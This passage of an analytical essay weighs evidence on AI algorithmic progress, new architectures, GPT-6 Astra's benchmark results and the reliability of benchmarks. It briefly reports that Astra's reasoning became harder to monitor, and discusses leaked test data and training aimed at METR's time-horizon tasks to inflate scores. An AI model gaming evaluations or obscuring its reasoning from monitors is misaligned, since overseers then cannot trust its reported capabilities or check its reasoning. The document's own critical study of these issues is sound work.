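This account conflicts with an estimate by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), he guessed that the yearly gain from better algorithms had risen to "maybe ~4x/year", from the roughly 1.68x his team at OpenAI had estimated in 2020. His figure covers changes to the architecture and ways of running a model more efficiently on its hardware. He says leading companies regularly find improvements of about 1.2x, sometimes 2x, and once in a while 10x.

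Byrnes takes this to imply a gain of at least 3,000-fold in seven years, which he finds unbelievable. He suspects double counting. Suppose a company uses 60 per cent of its chips' capacity, then buys more chips and drops to 40 per cent because the larger cluster is harder to coordinate. If its engineers bring the figure back up to 60 per cent, they might call this a 1.5-fold gain in efficiency. But anyone who estimates the company's compute from its number of chips, assuming a constant 60 per cent, has already counted that gain.

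The objection to double counting is sound, but 3,000 may be an unfair reading of Amodei, who gave 4 as the current rate and 1.68 as an earlier one. If the rate was 1.68 until 2020 and then rose steadily to 4 by 2025, the total for seven years would be about 330. Some of that could come from data, which would make the disagreement much smaller.

Byrnes checks his own account against nanochat, a small open project that matches GPT-2 on a set of knowledge and reasoning tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019 and training nanochat costs $73, a 600-fold difference. He suggests the saving might combine 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning methods, 2.5-fold from adapting software to the chips and 8-fold from better data. These factors multiply to 600, but he chose them to be plausible and did not measure them, so other combinations would fit equally well.

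An online reply to Byrnes's essay, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* (2026), lists 15 recent techniques that Gundlach and colleagues never tested. One of them, an optimiser called Muon, may double efficiency by itself. One of the researchers responded that their study covers innovations only up to mid-2023. The reply also compares Gopher, a DeepMind model from 2021, with two openly published model families from 2023. Gopher matched their scores on a common-sense test with about a tenth of the compute, and no published technique obviously explains why. Byrnes answered that DeepMind had trained Gopher on about 20 times as much text from books. Unpublished methods could also be responsible, and there isn't enough public information to tell which explanation is right.

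### How uncertain the yearly rates are

Anson Ho, who led the 2024 regression, has since reviewed the whole literature for Epoch AI and is sceptical of his own result. The regression assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill showed that dropping this assumption could make the estimated rate of progress up to nine times slower, which Ho calls "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

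A simpler method is to pick a level of performance and track how little compute a model needs to reach it. This avoids some of the assumptions, but the result depends on very few models. For example, GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the compute. If that rate continued for a year, the gain would be 5¹², or about 240 million-fold.

Ho's own best guess is that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about 10-fold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true rate is between 2-fold and 50-fold. This is faster than the other estimates here partly because it includes post-training. He admits that the rate is hard to reconcile with what is known about the models. It would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, yet their designs are fairly similar. He thinks better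 data and the growing benefit of a few older innovations help explain this, but is not sure they are enough. The wide range is consistent with a large contribution from architecture but doesn't provide much evidence for one.

### Altman's bet on another architecture

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has bet that researchers will find another new architecture "as big of a gain as transformers [were] to LSTMs", and said that AI models are now clever enough to help look for it. In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling* (March 2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who has long argued that larger language models will not lead to human-level AI, reads the remark as a retreat from confidence in scaling.

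That reading probably goes too far. Altman seems to have made the remark in February at TreeHacks, a student event at Stanford, when asked about undervalued areas of research. In the same talk, according to The Stanford Daily's *Sam Altman projects AGI development, AI integration at TreeHacks* (2026), he told second-year students they would graduate into a world with artificial general intelligence. He was apparently predicting a further gain and did not say OpenAI had already found the architecture.

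The size of the gain he had in mind is unclear, because estimates for the transformer vary widely: 9.6-fold in the regression, 77-fold at 2017 budgets and 352-fold at 2023 budgets. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute behind notable models grows 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, a 10-fold gain equals about 20 months of growth in compute, and a 352-fold gain a little over four years.

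Their reconstruction gives some reason to take the bet seriously. If most past progress came from a few large changes, future progress may as well. Small experiments can miss such changes, so a good design may already exist that nobody has tested at sufficient scale. Growing budgets make such tests more affordable. Byrnes also expects a shift away from today's language models. His account fits the idea that developers quickly use up the easy gains within one approach and then need a new one, though he does not consider the history of language models strong evidence for this.

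However, the argument rests on the only change of architecture in the past decade with an effect this large, and one example is weak evidence of how often such changes occur. The transformer also replaced a design whose steps could not run in parallel, a severe disadvantage on modern chips. A successor would have to beat the transformer, which doesn't have that weakness and which thousands of people have spent nine years improving. Ho makes a related point in his review for Epoch AI, asking why nobody has found such innovations already if they are easy to find. Altman also has a financial interest in optimism about AI, since OpenAI needs to raise large amounts of money.

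AI systems that do research could change the odds, as Altman suggests. The evaluator METR (2026) compared the cost-effectiveness of AI agents and people at speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small transformer. Each further 1 per cent improvement cost very roughly $2,500 in human labour. In preliminary runs costing more than $10,000, the agents were more cost-effective than people only up to a budget of between zero and $3,000. Those results date from July 2026, and newer models may do better. But the task involves making small improvements to a known design, which can be scored quickly and reliably. Finding a design whose advantage appears only at large scale would also require expensive training runs, even if the researchers were cheaper.

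## Deployed systems: cost, speed and the case of GPT-6 Astra

Estimates of algorithmic progress mostly measure training compute, but customers notice what a system can do, how long it takes and how much it costs. Some architectural changes reduce time or cost without being meant to raise benchmark scores. Others reach customers together with new data, training methods and software, so it is hard to tell how much the architecture contributed. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, illustrates this difficulty.

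### DeepSeek Sparse Attention

An AI agent working on a large program may have to read hundreds of thousands of tokens, and ordinary attention compares each token with every earlier one. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced a method that needs less computation, DeepSeek Sparse Attention, in its experimental model V3.2-Exp and kept it in V3.2. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), this was the only change to the architecture since V3.1-Terminus, the model DeepSeek continued training from.

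For each new token, an attention layer now works in three steps:

1. A small component called the lightning indexer scores every earlier token for its relevance to the current one.
2. The layer selects the tokens with the highest scores. *IndexCache* (2026), a proposal for speeding up the method, gives their number as 2,048.
3. The main attention runs as usual, but only on the selected tokens.

The score of an earlier token s for the current token t is

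I(t,s) = Σ_j w(t,j) · ReLU(q(t,j) · k(s)).

Here k(s) is a key for the earlier token, and each q(t,j) is one of several queries for the current token. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the weights w(t,j) set how much each query counts. If two queries have weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and match a key with strengths of 2 and −1, the score is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.2. The indexer needs little compute because it uses few queries and low-precision numbers.

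In a text of 100,000 tokens, ordinary attention makes about 5 billion comparisons per layer. When each token is compared with at most 2,048 selected tokens, the main attention makes about 200 million comparisons, or 25 times fewer. There is no saving for texts of 2,048 tokens or fewer, because the layer selects every token.

The indexer reduces the saving because it still has to score every earlier token. *IndexCache* describes it as needing an order of magnitude less computation than the main attention. If each of its comparisons takes a tenth of the computation of a full one, indexing the 100,000 tokens takes as much computation as 500 million full comparisons. The total saving is then about 7-fold, and it can't exceed 10-fold however long the text is. *IndexCache* therefore proposes that layers share their selections. If only one layer in four ran its own indexer, the saving would be about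 15-fold. All these figures are for attention alone, so the saving for the whole model is smaller.

DeepSeek adapted an existing model instead of training a new one from scratch. It first froze the model and trained only the indexer, so that the indexer's scores matched the weights full attention gave each token. It then switched on the selection and trained the whole model further. Comparing the model before and after this change is closer to a controlled experiment than comparing most pairs of releases, although the later model also had more training.

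Sparse attention keeps every earlier token available, unlike the fixed-size memory that made Mamba fail at looking up phone numbers. A layer can therefore still find one exact detail in a long text if the indexer gives it a high enough score. The model still has to store all the earlier tokens, so the method saves computation but not memory. A task that depends on more than 2,048 tokens at once, such as counting a common word in a whole book, could be harder than with full attention.

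### Experts, hybrids and diffusion

Mixture-of-experts layers reduce computation by sending each token through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. A router scores the experts for each token, picks the best few and combines their outputs. With 64 experts of equal size and 4 in use, a token needs a sixteenth of the computation that all 64 would take. The company running the model still has to keep every expert in memory, so the design suits a service with many simultaneous users better than a single laptop.

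Hybrid designs, which mix attention layers with recurrent ones, use less memory because only the attention layers store keys and values for every token. A model with attention in one layer out of four needs about a quarter of the usual storage for a long text. If a chip has 40 gigabytes free for this storage and each conversation takes 4 gigabytes with the ordinary design, the chip can serve 10 users at once, compared with nearly 40 using the hybrid. The hybrid that Waleffe and colleagues built had attention in an even smaller share of its layers.

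Diffusion language models are designed mainly for speed. An ordinary model produces one token per pass through the network, so a 500-token answer takes 500 consecutive passes. A diffusion model starts with a block of blank or scrambled tokens and revises many of them in each pass. If 50 passes were enough, the answer would take a tenth as many passes. Each pass involves more computation, but much of it can run in parallel. Transformers had the same advantage over LSTMs in training, and diffusion models extend it to text generation.

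The company Inception develops diffusion language models under the name Mercury. ARC Prize's *Results*, a list of scores kept by the non-profit behind the ARC-AGI benchmarks, includes a preview of Mercury 3 alongside several DeepSeek models. ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 consist of visual puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar games without instructions.

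| Model | Date (2026) | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | July | 89.0% | 61.4% | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | August | 90.5% | 61.3% | – |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | September | 94.5% | 72.9% | 3.26% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, updated | October | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.81% |
| Mercury 3 Preview | October | 88.5% | 61.8% | 0.17% |

Mercury 3 Preview and the July version of V4 Flash have almost the same scores on the two puzzle benchmarks, although they produce text in very different ways. The list doesn't include speed, so readers can't tell from it whether Mercury is faster, as it was designed to be. Nor can they tell from the scores why V4.1 Flash gained five points on ARC-AGI-2 in about five weeks, though further training seems more likely than a new architecture in so short a time.

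### What a lower price buys

A lower price lets a customer make more attempts or give the model more text to read. Suppose a programmer has $12 to spend on fixing a bug. Each attempt costs $2 and succeeds one time in five. Six attempts give a 74 per cent chance of at least one success. If the price per token halves, the same budget pays for 12 attempts, and the chance rises to 93 per cent.

The model would need a success rate of 36 per cent instead of 20 to do equally well with only six attempts. A benchmark that allows one attempt per item would show that improvement but not the price cut. The programmer could also stay at six attempts and let the model read twice as much of the program each time.

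This calculation assumes that the programmer can recognise a correct fix, perhaps by running tests, and that the attempts are independent. The second assumption can be badly wrong. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the page announcing the model, gives results for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out how a program functions without seeing its source code. Sol solved 55.9 per cent of the tasks in one attempt and 68.7 per cent within four. If every attempt had an independent 55.9 per cent chance of success, Sol would have solved 96 per cent within four. It evidently kept failing many of the same tasks, so cheaper attempts would have helped much less than the formula predicts.

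The price per token also differs from the cost per task. Astra costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that this is 2.5 times Sol's price, but that Astra cost only 75 per cent more per task at maximum effort in tests by Artificial Analysis, an independent evaluation company. That would be consistent with Astra using about 30 per cent fewer tokens than Sol. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities* puts the extra cost at 50 per cent. It also notes growing demand for cheaper models that are good enough for a customer's needs, including DeepSeek V4.

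OpenAI's next major release, in November 2026, included GPT-6.2 Astra. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work with many steps, at less than a third of the cost. Most token prices had fallen by only 20 per cent, and the price of cached input (text the system has stored from an earlier request) had fallen by 60 per cent, so the new model must also have used fewer tokens. For a company that already used GPT-6 Astra for such work, the saving might matter more than the higher score.

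### Astra's uneven gains

The comparison between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra is complicated because both scores and efficiency changed, by very different amounts on different tests. These are some of the results that OpenAI published at the launch:

| Test | What it measures | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A mix of tasks | 60.9 | 61.2 |
| BrowseComp | Finding information online | 90.4% | 91.5% |
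| GPQA Diamond | Difficult science questions | 94.6% | 96.0% |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | Software engineering | 72.7% | 74.1% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | 65.7% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very difficult mathematics | 83.0% | 97.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Tasks at a computer's command line | 37.3% | 57.9% |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | Scientific work at the command line | 22.4% | 64.6% |

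The first four differences are small enough to be noise. TNW reports that OpenAI told Fortune most evaluation results vary by a few percentage points depending on the model version, the software around it and the run. OpenAI also changed five figures on its page after publication. For example, it changed Astra's rate of false statements on an internal test from 4.2 to 2 per cent, then back to 4.2.

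On OSWorld 2.0, the gain in speed was probably more important than the 6.9-point rise in score. OpenAI estimated from simulations that a task takes about 40 minutes with Astra and 75 with Sol. If a score of 100 per cent on one task counts as one unit of work, Astra completes about 1.09 units an hour and Sol 0.53. Astra therefore does roughly twice as much work in the same time, though its score is only about a tenth higher.

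These times are simulated, and customers may see different ones. OpenAI also released faster software for controlling a computer alongside the model. It reports that, on another benchmark, Astra with the new software completed tasks 1.9 times as fast as Sol with the existing software. That gain can't all be attributed to the architecture, because some of it may have come from the software.

Astra's score on the Intelligence Index is almost unchanged, although the model improved in some areas and got worse in others. Artificial Analysis found that the hallucination rate on its knowledge benchmark fell from 92 to 51 per cent with Astra, and that Astra did better on long professional tasks. But according to TNW, Astra did worse than Sol on a benchmark weighted by the economic value of tasks, and on tests of banking support, scientific programming and reasoning about long texts.

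The loss on long texts seems to conflict with another of OpenAI's results, in which Astra scored 96.3 per cent and Sol 73.8 per cent on a test of finding several items in texts of 512,000 to a million tokens. Both results could be right, because finding a passage and reasoning about it are different abilities.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the software around the model

The most widely quoted comparison between the two models is 99.9 per cent for Astra and 7.8 for Sol on ARC-AGI-3. Those figures come from different test conditions. A harness is the software that connects a model to a task, controls its tools and decides what it can remember between steps. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results with two harnesses:

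- The standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface. The model has to write down whatever it wants to remember.
- The Provider Adapter uses the company's own memory features. It keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories instead of discarding the oldest parts.

Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness, at a cost of $26,098, and 99.9 per cent with the adapter, at a cost of $18,817. Sol scored 7.8 per cent with the standard harness, so the comparable gain is from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent, which is still very large.

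The harness had already made a large difference to Sol. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Bigio and Sanders explain that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after each move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also removed the oldest messages once a record exceeded 175,000 characters. Changing these two features, with no change to the model's parameters, raised Sol's score on the public set of games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent and cut its output to a sixth.

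Another existing model made an even larger jump. TNW reports that the chip company Nvidia built a harness that enabled Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model that had scored 30.2 per cent, to complete every level. A near-perfect result on ARC-AGI-3 is thus possible without a new architecture or further training, so a score of 99.9 per cent is weak evidence of what changed inside Astra. Nvidia's result does not, however, explain Astra's lead with the standard harness.

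ARC-AGI-3's scoring may also make progress look abrupt, because the score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands a game's rules, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do. It had expected AI systems to go on needing many more actions than people even after they could complete the games. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. A modest improvement at working out rules could therefore produce a large jump in the score, much as a small fall in the error rate can determine whether a long task succeeds.

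A jump this large would have been hard to predict from the earlier puzzles, ARC-AGI-2, on which Sol scored 92.5 per cent and Astra 95.0. Google's Gemini 4 Argon later scored 91.3 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, slightly less than Sol, but 97.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize lists these results without stating which harness each one used, so some of the difference on ARC-AGI-3 may come from test conditions.

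### What OpenAI has said about the architecture

Shortly before Astra's release, The Information reported that the model uses recurrent depth, or looping, in which a token passes through some layers more than once. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model...* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and other researchers there responded that they had limited the use of looping. Pachocki promised to share more about the architecture later. The training section of OpenAI's safety report on the model, *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), describes the data and reinforcement learning only in general terms and does not mention looping.

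Pachocki did say that the depth of the computation in OpenAI's current leading models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* explains that every pass through a repeated layer adds to this depth, just as an extra ordinary layer would.

Pachocki's statement rules out a model that repeats its layers hundreds of times before each token. It doesn't show whether Astra is deeper than Sol, or by how much, because he compared Astra with GPT-4, a much older model whose depth OpenAI hasn't published. The AI researcher and author Sebastian Raschka points out that a model with twice as many ordinary layers would also fit the description. He still thinks Astra is highly likely to use some form of looping, given the press report and the promising research on the method.

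If Astra uses loops, their average benefit may be modest. Raschka describes a September 2026 study, *SMELT*, which compared looped and ordinary mixture-of-experts models with about the same compute per token, number of parameters and memory for keys and values. The looped models needed an estimated 6.8 to 18 per cent less training compute to reach the same loss. Even an 18 per cent reduction in compute is equivalent to lowering the loss by only about 1 per cent with compute unchanged, based on the scaling curve of Kaplan and colleagues.

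Kahn reports much larger savings, 50 to 90 per cent, from other studies of looped transformers. As in the looping studies described earlier, these figures may depend on whether the researchers held compute or parameter count equal. Raschka cites Nanbeige4.2-3B, an openly available model from July 2026. It runs its 22 layers twice, which adds no parameters but nearly doubles the computation for each token.

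A 1 per cent fall in loss could still hide a larger gain on problems that require many steps in sequence. Tests in which Astra has to answer without writing out any reasoning are a better way to look for such a gain.

### Problems solved without written reasoning

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Astra mathematics competition problems and allowed no written reasoning. It measured each problem's difficulty by how long a person would need to solve it. According to OpenAI's system card, Astra solved half of the problems that take a person about 30.9 minutes, while Sol solved half of those that take 3.6 minutes. AISI warned that Astra's result might be too high because similar problems may have appeared in the model's training data.

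*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon*, an outside analysis, also found a large improvement. It compared Astra with GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, on 37 benchmarks without written reasoning. Its best guess for Astra's time horizon was 15 to 40 minutes, compared with 3 minutes for GPT-5.5.

That guess relies on an unusual assumption. Astra scored at least 98 per cent on 10 of the benchmarks, and the set had too few long tasks to show where it would begin to fail. The researchers therefore added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks that would take a person 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. This lowered their direct estimate from 150 minutes to about 19. A commenter objected that nothing in the data supports assuming Astra would fail every task of two to four hours. The improvement doesn't depend on the imaginary tasks, since Astra did better than GPT-5.5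 on most of the real ones.

| Test without written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Following a chain of lookups | 63% | 100% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen (number puzzles) | 3% | 15% |

Astra's perfect score on chains of lookups may reflect a deeper network, because each link depends on the one before. Astra could follow up to ten links. Its weak results on Sudoku and KenKen fit this explanation less well, since those puzzles also seem to need many dependent steps. Better training could also have taught the model to do more with the layers it has.

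Such scores can change without any change to the model. Adding a meaningless list of the numbers from 1 to 500 to the prompt raised Astra's accuracy on the competition problems by about 12 percentage points, apparently because the extra tokens let the network do more computation with the same number of layers. An improvement without written reasoning is therefore compatible with recurrent depth but doesn't establish it.

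### Shorter reasoning and looping

Astra also reaches a given accuracy with fewer written tokens than Sol. This may be because looping moves some of the reasoning inside the network, but Raschka argues that it needn't be, since any stronger model tends to make fewer mistakes and backtrack less. OpenAI's smaller GPT-5.6 Luna needs about 80 per cent more tokens than Sol for similar results, and that gap is usually explained by Sol being more capable, without reference to looping.

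He also discusses an August 2026 study of a different kind of recurrence, in which a model with a billion parameters passed its final internal state on to the next token. The model wrote shorter reasoning on mathematics problems and was at least as accurate. But its reasoning was no longer shorter once the researchers trained it to follow instructions. Post-training can thus remove an architecture's effect on reasoning length, and it could presumably also shorten reasoning without a new architecture.

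The system card also reports that Astra's reasoning became harder to monitor than Sol's, a change that capability scores do not record.

### Why the gains cannot be assigned to the architecture

Apart from any looping, OpenAI also changed how it trained Astra. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that Astra was the company's first model trained with more than 100,000 chips at its Stargate data centre in Texas, and the first that earlier models substantially helped to train. OpenAI credits work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment. It also trained the model specifically for professional settings.

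The pattern of gains fits these changes at least as well as it fits a deeper network. Astra improved a lot at operating computers, and Raschka cites reports that OpenAI bought tens of thousands of Macs to use as practice environments. In such training, the model receives a task and screenshots, chooses clicks and key presses, and gets feedback on whether it succeeded. On a test of locating items on a screen, Astra scored 92.7 per cent and Sol scored 76.9. Practice with real software is a more obvious explanation for that gain than extra passes through the same layers.

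Raschka thinks that better training methods and data are probably the main reasons for Astra's performance, and that looping may have helped a little. That seems the most plausible reading of the public evidence, but it is a judgement rather than a measurement. If looping made the larger training run more efficient or reinforcement learning more effective, its contribution would be mixed in with theirs.

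To separate the effects, OpenAI would have to run an ablation, training a second model without loops but with the same data, compute and post-training, and giving both models the same harness. It has published no such comparison. At Astra's scale, the second model would be extremely expensive, and a company with a working product has little commercial reason to pay for one.

A smaller experiment would cost less but might give the wrong answer. Raschka cites the 2025 study *Mixture-of-Recursions*, in which a router decides how many times each token passes through a repeated block. At the smallest size, 135 million parameters, the ordinary transformer did best. At larger sizes, the looped design caught up and often did better, though several results were very close at the largest training budget.

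## What fixed tests show about practical use

Most of the evidence so far consists of benchmark scores, which can mislead both about how good a system is and about how far apart two systems are. A test that inflates every model's score by the same amount exaggerates what they can all do but still shows the difference between them. If every strong model scores near the maximum, however, a large difference in capability can disappear from the scores. The difference between systems matters more for judging a new architecture, although most studies of benchmarks focus on how good a system is.

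### Ceilings and wrong answer keys

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and the answer key is wrong for 20 of them. An older model scores 96 per cent and a newer one 98, so the older model loses 40 marks and the newer one loses 20. If both models answer those 20 questions correctly, each loses 20 marks because of the faulty key. The older model then made 20 real mistakes and the newer one made none, even though the number of lost marks only halved.

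The same two scores could also mean no improvement. Perhaps the newer model's training data included the answer key, and the model repeats the key's wrong answers to 10 of the faulty questions. It loses marks on the other 10 faulty questions, so its remaining 10 lost marks are real mistakes on sound questions. With the 10 wrong answers it copied, it made 20 mistakes, the same number as the older model.

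Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, looked for such faults in 15 benchmarks, many of which researchers had largely stopped using because models did so well on them. They gave the questions to several leading models and checked by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong answer keys and removed bad questions. This method misses any faulty question on which all the models agree with the key, so there may be more faults than they found.

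The researchers sampled 250 questions from SQuAD 2.0, a reading test, then removed 66 and corrected 6. A worker had written one of the bad questions, "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?", by changing one word of a sensible question. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the paper's introduction gives an error rate of 5 per cent, but its detailed counts show 27 faulty questions out of 300, or 9 per cent.

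On most of the benchmarks, faulty questions accounted for more than half of the models' apparent mistakes. But the models also made real mistakes, and even after the corrections, none of them got everything right on most of the tests. One question described someone who stirred coffee with a pen until "it" got full of ink, and most of the models answered that "it" was the pen. When asked which of two events came second, several models named the first event more than 85 per cent of the time.

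Developers usually stop using a benchmark once models score 90 to 95 per cent, which Vendrow and colleagues argue leaves developers little incentive to remove the models' remaining errors. Those errors matter a great deal in long tasks. If 5 per cent of the answer key is wrong, a model that is right 99 per cent of the time scores about 94.1 per cent, and one that is right 99.9 per cent of the time scores about 94.9 per cent. The scores differ by less than a point, although the second model could complete tasks ten times as long if errors were independent.

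### FrontierMath Tier 4

A test can go from too hard to too easy quickly. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems that Epoch AI launched in July 2025. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of them, each condensing weeks of research into a question whose answer software can check. According to a report by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), Epoch AI once wrote that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades. Fourteen months after the launch, Epoch AI declared the test saturated.

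| Model | Version of the test | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch, July 2025 | Original | about 5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Original | 19% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Original | 38% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Corrected | 83.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Corrected | 97.6% |

The test changed between the third row and the fourth. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all FrontierMath problems. The share rose to 42 per cent after mathematicians checked them. Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems and removed 7, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. If the expected answers to all 19 were wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored only about 62 per cent on the original Tier 4.

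The corrections cannot explain the whole rise. At launch, all the models together had solved only 3 of the 50 problems. Even if all three were among the 31 problems that Epoch AI left unchanged, the models had solved less than 10 per cent of those 31.

Two of the 43 remaining problems are public and do not count towards the score, so Astra's 97.6 per cent means it solved 40 out of 41. A future model can improve on Astra by only one problem, however much better it is at mathematics. Small gaps between other models also represent very few problems. The Chinese report gives Claude Fable 5 a score of 90.2 per cent and OpenAI gives it 87.8, a difference of one problem.

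The score also depends only on the final answer, so a model that guesses correctly from numerical patterns would get the same score as one that finds a proof. Jay Pantone, who wrote the last problem to be solved, said that earlier AI systems tended to look for numerical shortcuts, while Astra's solution resembled his own.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) describes a harder test that requires complete proofs. It contains 68 problems that were open in August 2026, and the AI has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. With a budget of $300 per problem, Astra solved two problems (3 per cent) and four other systems solved none. The answers could not have leaked, because nobody knew them. But the test cannot yet rank the four systems that scored zero, just as the older test can barely rank a system above Astra.

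### Leaked questions and training for the test

A benchmark score overstates a model's ability if the model's training data included the questions or answers. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Older flaws are widely discussed online and could be in the training data, so OpenAI built a second version from flaws from the previous three months.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
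|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 78.5% | 100.0% |
| ExploitBench, June–August 2026 flaws | 5.5% | 39.0% |

Both models did far worse on the new version. Leaked information may explain some of the drop, but recent flaws may also be harder to exploit, and the two versions may count success slightly differently. The relative gap between the models grew, with Astra scoring 1.3 times as high as Sol on the original and 7 times as high on the new version. So scores on the original probably overstated how good both models were and obscured much of the difference between them.

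FrontierMath can also be checked for leaks, because OpenAI, which paid for the benchmark, has access to only some of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI keeps the rest private. In the original Tier 4, OpenAI had 28 of the 48 private problems. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 per cent of these and 55 per cent of the 20 that OpenAI did not have. On the easier tiers, OpenAI had all the problems but only some of the solutions. There the model solved 52 per cent of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42 per cent of the others. Neither difference was statistically significant. The Tier 4 result is mild evidence against a large leak in that tier, but a small one would be hard to detect with so few problems.

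Companies can also improve a score without seeing the questions, by training on similar ones. The essay *How to game the METR plot* makes this point about METR's time horizons, which measure the length of task a model can complete. In the version it discusses, only 14 tasks covered the range that mattered for the best models, and most were cybersecurity exercises or machine-learning projects. AI companies deliberately train for both kinds of work, and solving one or two more of the 14 tasks would noticeably lengthen a model's estimated horizon. The essay does not accuse companies of doing this for the sake of METR's graph, but it argues that progress on the graph may not extend to work that companies train for less.

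### Code that passes the tests and code that people accept

SWE-bench Verified gives a model a real bug report from an open-source project and checks its solution by running the project's tests. Users usually also want code that is readable, follows the project's conventions and leaves the rest of the program intact.

METR (2026) asked maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project adopts, to review solutions written by AI agents from mid-2024 to late 2025. The Decoder reports that four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 changes. According to LeadDev, the researchers also mixed in changes written by people to account for maintainers who reject good work. Even after adjusting for inconsistent decisions, METR found that maintainers would reject about half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

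A model with a slightly higher test score could therefore produce fewer usable solutions. Suppose one model's solutions pass the tests for 60 of 100 bugs and maintainers accept half of those solutions, while another's pass for 62 and maintainers accept 45 per cent. The first model produces 30 usable solutions and the second about 28. METR did not show that this happens between any particular pair of models, but LeadDev's account suggests that rejection rates vary by model, from about half to two-thirds.

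METR warns against treating the result as a fixed limit on what the agents could do. The agents had no chance to revise their work in response to comments, as a human programmer would. Some of the rejected changes might have needed only one more round of revision.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that a project's tests often check for one particular solution, so they can fail code that solves the problem in another way. Bug reports also leave out details that the original programmers settled in conversation. Epoch AI estimated that 5 to 10 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified are flawed. The evidence from maintainers suggests that, for the models METR studied, code unacceptable to users passed the tests much more often than acceptable code failed them.

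### Trials with people at work

A more direct approach is to measure whether AI helps people finish real work, as Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR did in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They recruited 16 developers, who chose 246 real tasks from projects they had contributed to for years. The researchers randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI tools.

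The developers expected AI to make them 24 per cent faster, but they took 19 per cent longer when they could use it (95 per cent confidence interval: 2 to 39 per cent). Afterwards they still believed it had made them 20 per cent faster. Users' estimates of a system's benefit can therefore be as wrong as estimates based on benchmarks.

The projects were large, and the developers already knew them well, so the tools could help them less than they would help a newcomer. The trial also used models from early 2025. METR estimated that the best models then could complete tasks that take people about an hour only half the time, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current systems. The trial does show that a model can do well on programming benchmarks and still slow down a skilled programmer.

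METR repeated the experiment with later tools and reported the results in February 2026. Developers who had taken part in the first trial now finished tasks in an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI, and new recruits in 4 per cent less. Both confidence intervals included zero. METR also considered the data unreliable, because some developers refused to work without AI and others did not submit the tasks they most wanted to use it for. This would tend to make the tools look less helpful than they were.

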